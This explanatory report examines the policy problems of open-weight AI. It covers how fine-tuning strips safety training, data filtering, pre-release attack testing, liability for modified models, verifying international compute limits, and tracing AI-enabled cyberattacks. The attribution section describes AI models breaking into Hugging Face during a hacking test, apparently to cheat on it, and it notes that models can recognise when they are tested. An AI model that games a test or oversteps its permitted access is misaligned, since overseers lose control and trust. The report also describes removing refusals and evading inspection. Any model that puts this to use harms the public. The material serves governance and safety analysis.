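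This gap between what inventors claim and what others find is common. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for several hundred training steps. The gap can arise without dishonesty, because inventors usually test a few settings, whereas an attacker can keep changing them until something works.

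Some of these methods may be more useful for hosted models. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned one defence to this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family from 0.56 to 0.07. A provider could keep attackers closer to these conditions by limiting training steps and rejecting openly harmful data, but it can't impose these limits on someone who has the weights.

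The newest proposals are more modest. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) suggests that developers publish a model with most of its weights open to training, but freeze or encrypt a small part that matters for safety. It does not cover attackers who remove, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The extra work may stop casual users, but a capable group could do it once and share the result with everyone else.

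### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Safety training usually changes a model's outputs without removing what it has learned, which helps explain why so little fine-tuning can undo it. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw all the text, and others saw versions from which the researchers had removed documents related to biological threats. To find these documents, they first searched the text for a list of technical terms. About nine documents in ten contained too few of the terms to need further checking, and the rest were flagged. In the more selective version of the filter, used in the last phase of training, a small language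 model read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or 8% of documents in the main phase and 9% in the last. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons but is not itself dangerous. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not suffer.

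More importantly, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning the missing subjects after the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about those subjects. Defences added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one of those defences, but it did not restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

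The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would have cost around $100 at a few dollars per chip-hour. Writing about tamper resistance in general, Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Finding enough good text on a dangerous subject may be a bigger obstacle than the cost, though they say it is unclear how big.

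However, the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for some of what it never learned. Adding a second defence that disrupts the model's handling of such material helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer supplied. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. That is true of simple facts, but it is less reassuring if the model can explain a difficult paper or combine information from several.

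OpenAI's results with gpt-oss look different, but the company removed less text about the subject. It filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology data sets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Halving the data leaves plenty of text about a subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove their subject entirely. Their models were also far smaller and less capable, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, says a capable enough model might work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning. Nobody has published a test of thorough filtering on a model near the frontier that could settle this.

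Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because attacking software requires largely the same knowledge as writing and defending it. Biologists similarly complain that a filter that removes virology makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. That would work for a hosted model, but the complete version would be as vulnerable to theft as any other model's weights.

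Despite these limits, filtering has the best evidence of any defence for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, ranks it among the most durable defences. But a developer has to decide to filter before training starts, and if the filter misses something, the only complete remedy may be to retrain the model.

### Attacking the model before releasing it

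A developer that can't stop people from altering its model can still test what altered versions could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with the larger version of gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and good data but could not have built such a model from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed intact. They then tried to maximize its biology skills by training it on specialist data and web browsing, and its hacking skills by training it on security puzzles.

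The altered model scored much higher on several biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four further tests, done with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight DeepSeek model that could also browse the web. It was still worse than o3 at hacking.

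OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and therefore overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. In that respect the comparison was cautious, but the company was judging its own product against its own threshold. The result also applies only to the methods of 2025. People can keep working on published weights for years, with better training techniques and tools than the testers had.

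Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model for which they could find such a test reported before release. Thinking Machines has since run a similar test on its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests and found them no more helpful with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. But Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals, not trying to add dangerous skills, and its account gives no scores. Its test is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's of what a well-funded attacker could do.

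Thinking Machines also recommends offering hosted fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights, which would let the provider see what users try to do while it can still stop them. This stage appears to have been short or absent for Inkling, since Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were already available when the company announced hosted fine-tuning.

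Z.ai and Concordia AI say worst-case testing is necessary before an open release, and recommend repeating it after any important change to the model's data, training or tools. They also want a lower limit on dangerous ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. This follows from the evidence on tampering, because a hosted model's safeguards can compensate for some dangerous knowledge, but a developer publishing weights should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

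### Who should answer for a modified model?

If someone alters an open-weight model and it then causes harm, the original developer and the person who altered it can each blame the other. Z.ai and Concordia AI treat the question of who is responsible as unsettled. They report that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whoever modifies a model becomes its "provider", with a provider's duties, once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also points to the EU's 2024 product liability directive as a way to hold companies responsible for the modified models they deploy.

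A rule based on significant change works well for a company that turns a general model into a specialised one. It is less clear how the rule applies to someone who removes a model's refusals, which takes very little training and barely changes the model's capabilities. A regulator could say that the systemic risk has changed, but the developer would already have known that somebody was likely to do this.

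There are good reasons to hold the modifier responsible. The modifier decided to make the change, knows what data went into it, and is often the only person who could have prevented the harm. Making the first developer pay for everything strangers do with its model would discourage open release, including by universities and small companies that could never afford the claims.

The person who modifies a model may be anonymous, penniless or in a country that won't cooperate. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who is accountable. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights which model a modified version came from, but not who modified it. Hosting sites can remove harmful versions and ask uploaders to identify themselves, but they struggle to check thousands of models, and new uploads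 often omit the original developer's conditions of use.

The fairest way to divide responsibility would be by what each party could have foreseen and prevented. The first developer should answer for releasing dangerous abilities that a competent worst-case test would have revealed, since it knew that refusals would not last. Anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards or adds a dangerous skill should answer for doing so. A company that damages the safeguards by accident should have to retest the model before offering it to the public. The provider of a hosted model carries out the training and has the chance to examine it, so it should share responsibility if it skips reasonable checks. Given the base rates, missing one harmful job in 10,000 probably would not by itself prove carelessness.

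To help determine where a harmful ability came from, investigators could remove the refusals from the original model and test whether it can already do the harmful task. If it can, the ability came from the original developer, and if it can't, the modifier probably added it. Often, the modifier will have improved an ability that was already there. Courts would find such cases easier to judge if developers had to give a regulator the results of their worst-case tests before publishing the weights.

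## Could inspectors tell whether a country is keeping to limits on AI?

A regulator can demand test results only from developers in its own country, so a government that agrees with a rival to limit AI will want other evidence that the rival's laboratories are keeping to the limits. So far, the United States and China have agreed on little that anyone could inspect. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to check more ambitious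 commitments. It finds that the possible methods vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both governments will take more research and testing.

Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size, or to test every large model for dangerous abilities before using it widely. Inspectors would have to know where each country's AI chips are, what the chips are running, and whether a declared model or training job is what the country says it is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into four claims to check:

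- The country ran its declared jobs as described.
- Those jobs complied with the rules.
- Its known data centres did no other large jobs.
- It has no hidden data centres.

A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever claim is hardest to check, so an inspection system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues consider only computing jobs that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on much more ordinary computing, and inspectors who relied on sampling would struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

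### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Each country would declare its data centres and keep a register of the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, look for a random sample of the chips by their unique identifiers, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them. They estimated that governments could set up the register and the chip counts within a year if they wanted to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes inspections as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

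New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it until its owner destroys it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests also asking buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A buyer who had secretly passed the chips on would have trouble producing them.

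Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Combining measurements from several servers can narrow down the area. A chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips were probably not secure enough against a capable state, and that better ones would take at least two years.

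The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track exported chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. The American chip industry's association called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. Even if tracking is feasible, a system that catches smugglers might not stop a government that can take chips apart in its own laboratories.

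The hardest part of inspection is finding undeclared chips among the millions already in use. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Working from those figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units that look like those of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. One automated system for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above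 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four sites below that level.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites. But a country could make its sites harder to find by trying to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

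### Checking what the chips are running

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each would, if it worked fully, provide evidence on all four claims.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Limited versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared job | Needs new analysis methods, and the strongest version needs new hardware |
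| Power and other sensors, with re-running | More computing than the declared jobs explain | Needs research and a computer both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Ready, but loyal or frightened staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Ready, but staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and plans | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

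A chip that records its own activity would provide the most detailed evidence. It would start only with approved system software, which would log each job and sign the log with the chip's secret key. Inspectors could then check that a particular model came from particular code and data. But chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke one of Intel's certified security components with a laptop. Flaws built into the hardware usually can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

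Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing machines. One such device, a network tap, copies a random sample of the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, which inspectors could later compare with the declared jobs. The proposal doesn't address undeclared chips. Taps are also of little use if inspectors can't decrypt the data.

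Power meters show how heavily chips are being used but not what they are computing. Inspectors would therefore compare the computing available with the computing the declared jobs need. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 900,000 chip-days. If the declared jobs should have taken 850,000, the other 50,000 could have gone to a secret job or been lost to inefficient programming. Chips may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, so inspectors have to estimate what was achievable for each job. A 10% error in that estimate would be about 85,000 chip-days, more than the 50,000 left unexplained.

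To check that a declared job is real, inspectors can re-run randomly chosen pieces of it and compare the results. If 5% of the pieces are false, 60 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. Re-running a real job may not give exactly the same results, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. A dishonest country could also write code that loads results prepared in advance. Better tests can limit both problems, but the methods need more research.

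Re-running also requires access to some of a country's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", whose machines the inspectors supply and operate while the inspected country controls what leaves the room. The cluster might report only whether a job passed. It could also test a model for dangerous abilities, although inspectors would need to know that the tested model was the one the country uses. In an early trial, the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The results are only as reliable as the tests, and models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

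Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler way to stop large training runs, by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. For 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, a full exchange is 1.6 trillion bits, which would take about four and a half hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. The same connection could carry roughly 3 million tokens of text a second, which is plenty for serving customers. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. However, training methods that exchange gradients less often or compress them would make the limit less effective.

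These methods can make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Re-running a declared job shows that it took place, and power readings help show whether the same chips did anything else. Neither can reveal a hidden data centre, but an employee or a spy might. The technical checks are also harder to beat because cheating requires people to alter the chips or write misleading code, and any of them might disclose it.

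The more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a team that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a team of ten, it would be under 10%. A government could also choose loyal people and watch them closely, and fewer people need to know as AI systems do more of the work. Baker and colleagues propose formal whistleblower programmes, which could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards, to make reporting safer and more attractive.

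Both groups are cautiously optimistic. Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon, because inspectors' physical access can often make up for missing technology. As a last resort, inspectors could have chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Baker and colleagues warn that a country could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, they found little work on the specific problems.

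### Why fine-tuning is harder to see than pre-training

Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights used for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only those count towards *N*.

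Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's maximum. Pre-training might use 10 trillion tokens, while a fine-tuning job might use 100 million. The electricity figures assume about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling.

| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
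| Chip-days | About 174,000 | About 1.7 |
| Possible duration | 17 days on 10,000 chips | 1.3 hours on 32 chips |
| Electricity | About 4.2 million kilowatt-hours | About 42 kilowatt-hours |

The fine-tuning job takes one hundred-thousandth as much computing as the pre-training run and uses less electricity than many electric cars need for one full charge. That is smaller than the margin of error of any power measurement at a large data centre. The 85,000 chip-days that inspectors might misjudge in the earlier example would be enough for only about half of this pre-training run, but for nearly 50,000 fine-tuning jobs.

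Re-running randomly chosen pieces of declared work doesn't help much either. If a country hid the fine-tuning job as one false piece among 100,000 equal pieces, inspectors would have to re-run 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Limits on connections don't stop the job, because all of it can run within one small group of chips. A handful of people could carry it out, so a whistleblower is also less likely.

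Even strict treaty proposals set limits far above this level. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in several proposals. A 2025 draft treaty that Scher helped to write would monitor training that uses more than 10²² operations and forbid using more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. The first limit is about 170 times the size of the fine-tuning job in the table, and the second is about 1,700 times its size. A limit low enough to cover that job would also cover a huge number of harmless ones.

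Some fine-tuning is large enough to notice. When OpenAI tested what a well-funded attacker could add to its open-weight model, it assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that pays for about two to three weeks on 1,000 chips. Inspectors might spot such a job in a declared data centre, but satellites could not reliably find a secret data centre with only 1,000 chips. Inspectors therefore have some chance of noticing a serious effort to add a dangerous skill, but almost none of noticing the removal of a model's safeguards.

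Controlling where the weights are would be more practical. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a powerful model's weights inside a closely guarded data centre and monitoring everything that happens there. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip records and thorough network taps could track every copy of such a model, and so might reveal even small uses of it. This works only if no copy has escaped. For an open-weight model, a treaty can realistically limit what developers train and publish, but not what people do with the model afterwards.

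### Could a treaty limit AI research?

Any fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve, so some people who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI also want to restrict research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures governments could use to check compliance with such restrictions. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which already exist, would probably be the most useful for finding secret projects. Scher points to an American financial regulator that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At companies that declare themselves, an AI system could read the code and experiment records and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also work there permanently, as they do at American nuclear power plants.

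Small experiments are the main obstacle. Scher cites research finding that developers worked out about half of the technical improvements used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Some research is easier to notice. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. They also have to use a new method in a large training run to get much benefit from it. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors check the training code on all large monitored groups of chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still discover a new method, but it would have trouble using it on the world's largest groups of chips without revealing it.

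The number of people who can advance the best models is also fairly small, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative. The estimate would be less relevant if AI systems could do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts. Governments could try to allow only models that can't do such research, but testers can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

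Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem and is uncertain overall about how well countries could verify limits on research. Countries could probably stop known companies from openly defying the limits, but they couldn't be confident that no government was running a small secret programme. That level of verification is a weak basis for a treaty if a government believes that a single undetected discovery by a rival could decide the outcome. It is more useful if the aim is to slow research down.

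Checking research also restricts freedom more than counting chips does. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, international search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. A government that already watches its scientists closely would accept these measures more readily than a democracy would, and could also use them to hide its own violations.

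### How nuclear inspectors deal with similar problems

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors have to establish that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues based their four claims on this distinction.

Correctness depends largely on material accounting. An operator records how much material a plant had at the start of a period, how much arrived and how much left. Inspectors measure what remains and compare it with the records. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90. If inspectors measure 88, the missing 2 kilograms may be a measurement error or a theft. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb.

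Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. But finding a chip in its rack doesn't show how it has been used, so inspectors also need to account for chip-hours. As with plutonium in a large plant, a small percentage error in that accounting can hide something important.

The IAEA also tries to detect a diversion in time for other countries to respond. Its traditional goal was to notice missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. It allowed a year for low-enriched uranium because that needs much more work before anyone can use it in a bomb. For AI, the equivalent is the time a country would need to exceed the agreed limit. The next table assumes the same chip speed as before and uses limits from the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

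| Limit on training | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |

Monthly visits could be frequent enough for the highest limit but not for the lowest, which would require continuous monitoring. Late detection is also worse for AI than for nuclear material. A country that diverts plutonium still has to build a weapon, whereas a trained model is ready to use and easy to copy. Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it has finished can't be sure of finding all the copies.

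Before 1991, the IAEA concentrated on material that countries had declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections, yet inspectors who entered after the Gulf War found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been checking declared material but had little power to look for anything else.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Countries that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including some research and equipment manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces and the surrounding environment. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

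An AI agreement could adopt much of this from the start. Countries could declare chip purchases, data-centre construction and large electricity connections as well as finished data centres, and allow visits to suspicious buildings at short notice. Inspectors could check buildings for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They would also need tips from national intelligence agencies, which have often alerted the IAEA to violations. But a right to inspect is only useful if governments are willing to use it. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has done so.

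Nuclear inspectors use environmental sampling, which has no good equivalent for AI. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that a laboratory can identify long afterwards, while a training run leaves only heat and a record of electricity use. Once the operators have deleted their files, the chips look the same as chips used for something harmless.

Secrecy is also a harder problem for AI inspections than for nuclear ones. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to build a bomb, but a person or device that examines a model closely may be able to steal it. Laboratories that want to keep out foreign spies would have to let a rival's inspectors install equipment beside their most valuable machines. Baker and colleagues propose simple devices with public designs, which both sides would take apart and examine before use. Security staff have good reason to refuse inspectors' equipment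 until such devices exist and have survived serious attempts to break them.

Inspectors will sometimes find suspicious but inconclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that they ask for an explanation, then examine the site more closely, and in extreme cases demand that some data centres stop work during the investigation. Stopping work would be expensive for an innocent country, so governments should agree in advance what evidence would justify it.

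## How can an AI-enabled attack be traced to those responsible?

The victim of a cyberattack may have only some odd log entries as evidence. Tracing those entries to a culprit was difficult before AI, and it is harder now, partly because "who did it?" covers several questions that can have different answers. The best-documented example is the intrusion of July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the hosting site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

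| Question | Evidence that may answer it | The July 2026 intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI carry out the attack? | Speed, volume and variety of actions in the victim's logs | Yes, as Hugging Face had worked out by 16 July |
| Which model was it? | Provider's logs, prompt histories on the attacker's machine, watermarks | Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased |
| Which account or computer did it use? | Network addresses, server names, stolen passwords | OpenAI's test machines, plus outsiders' accounts and machines |
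| Which person or organisation controlled it? | Identity checks, payment records, informants | OpenAI |
| Who gave the order? | Instructions to the model, intercepted messages, informants | Nobody ordered the intrusion, though OpenAI had ordered the test |
| What was the intent? | Instructions, the model's written reasoning, choice of targets | To cheat in the test, though accounts differ on how |

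A provider may know within minutes which account sent an attack's instructions, but if the account was stolen, the provider may never learn who was using it. Investigators can also trace an attack to a company without learning whether anyone there intended it.

### Traces left with the victim

An intruder leaves behind commands, files and network addresses, which usually show what happened more clearly than who did it. Attackers usually connect through rented or hacked computers, so the address in the victim's log belongs to a hosting company or another victim. Investigators then have to ask for that company's records, and the trail may cross several countries, any of which can refuse to help.

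The same traces can suggest that an AI carried out the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, day and night, including a weekend. Ordinary scanning software works much faster, so speed proves little by itself. The variety of the actions is better evidence, because a script repeats a fixed series of steps, while a language model can try something different when one approach fails. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but the agents kept finding other approaches.

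It is much harder to tell from the traces which model was used. A watermark in the model's text might help. In one common scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at each position, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. In unmarked text, about half the tokens will come from the favoured halves. If 140 tokens in a 200-token passage do, the developer can be nearly certain that its model wrote the passage, since a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 100 million passages.

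Attackers' commands are usually far shorter than 200 tokens, which makes a watermark harder to detect. A 20-token command written without the watermark would still contain 14 or more of the tokens it favours about 6% of the time by chance. Investigators could pool thousands of commands, but there is often only one correct way to write a command, which leaves the model no choice for the watermark to influence.

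Investigators can look for patterns in a model's output, such as how it names files or comments code, and compare them with samples from known models. At best, this shows which model was probably used, because attackers can tell a model to write differently, and a model distilled from another may pick up the original's patterns. Investigators could learn more by prompting the attacker's model directly, but they would usually have to seize the machine it runs on or catch the agent while it is still active.

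### What the provider and others know

The provider of a hosted model can see an attacker's instructions as well as their results, while a victim would see only the break-in. In a threat report, Anthropic described an extortionist who had turned off Claude's requests for confirmation, told it to answer in a language other than English, and supplied access details for companies and asked for help breaking into them. Similar records helped Anthropic attribute a 2025 spying campaign to a group it describes as Chinese state-sponsored.

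A provider may also hold a customer's name, phone number, payment details and network addresses. How useful these are depends on how carefully the provider checked them and whether the customer was the person using the account. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports that one criminal operation collected passwords and access keys on a large scale, and that those for AI providers were the largest category. The person named on an account may therefore be a victim of credential theft. When a customer buys access through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's account, and only the reseller knows who the customer is.

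Some attackers use several models at once. The security company CloudSEK found an operator running Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents together and giving them tasks over Telegram. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have seen the whole campaign in its own logs.

Providers' records rarely show who gave orders to the user. If a government hired the attacker, the evidence is more likely to come from an informant, an intercepted message or a payment. Intelligence agencies are reluctant to publish such evidence because it can expose the source.

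### If the attacker runs the model

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no account or logs with a provider, so AI companies are unlikely to notice the attack from their own records. The attacker can also leave out any watermark.

Some evidence survives on the attacker's own machine. Coding agents commonly save a history of prompts on the machine they run on, and attackers sometimes leave these files exposed online by mistake. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, draws on a large collection of these files. If the attacker rented chips for the model, the data centre may also have billing records.

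Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers Talos studied mostly used closed models, which suggests that providers' logs are still useful in many cases. But Talos collected histories from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so its sample was bound to over-represent closed models. Talos also saw one hacker switch to an uncensored model to finish the job after another model refused.

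The provider cannot see how a stolen model is used either, but investigators would learn much more from recognising it. If a company had never released the model, the suspects would be the company, the thief and anyone the thief had shared it with. Investigators would suspect the company first. To clear itself, it would need complete records of what its machines had been running, to show that the attack had not come from them.

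### Style, language and working hours

Investigators have traditionally looked for habits in an attacker's work, such as the language of code comments, mistakes that recur across attacks, and breaks at night and on a particular country's holidays. AI makes all of these clues less reliable. A model can write fluent messages in many languages and code in a generic style, and an agent can work through the night. AI also makes it easier to plant false clues. For example, an attacker who wants to look Russian can ask a model to write code comments in Russian.

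People still have to tell the agents what to do, and their instructions often contain clues to who they are. Cisco Talos concluded with medium confidence that one operator was a French speaker. The instruction file for the operator's AI assistant had English headings but French working notes, and recorded that the user dictated in French. Older methods still worked in another Talos case, where domain registration records linked a 2026 bulk-email operation to a website that had collected people's contacts without consent more than 15 years earlier.

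In June 2026 the research group OALABS published the session logs of an amateur who had used Claude and Codex. The logs documented breaches of at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The attacker had edited his résumé on a compromised server and accidentally confirmed his home internet address to the agent. Flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster* points out that his activity also matched business hours in Addis Ababa. Working hours, an old clue, can therefore still help trace an attack when a person is typing the prompts.

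These cases make attribution look easier than it is, because investigators learned of them through the attackers' carelessness. A capable intelligence service would be less likely to leave its prompt history on an open server.

### The comparison with nuclear forensics

Laboratories can learn a good deal about where plutonium came from by analysing a seized sample or the fallout from a bomb. The proportions of its isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) depend on the type of reactor that produced it and how long the fuel stayed inside. Trace impurities can indicate a particular process or plant.

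Investigators can also work out when plutonium was last purified. Purification removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of 14.3 years. If a sample now has *R* atoms of americium-241 for each atom of plutonium-241, it was last purified about 20.6 × ln(1 + *R*) years ago. A ratio of 0.62 gives about ten years. An attacker can't alter this evidence without reprocessing the material, and that would leave traces of its own.

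Model weights, like the material in a bomb, carry some signs of their origin. But a bomb scatters its material where investigators can collect it, whereas an AI-enabled attack leaves only the model's outputs, so the victim has no weights to examine.

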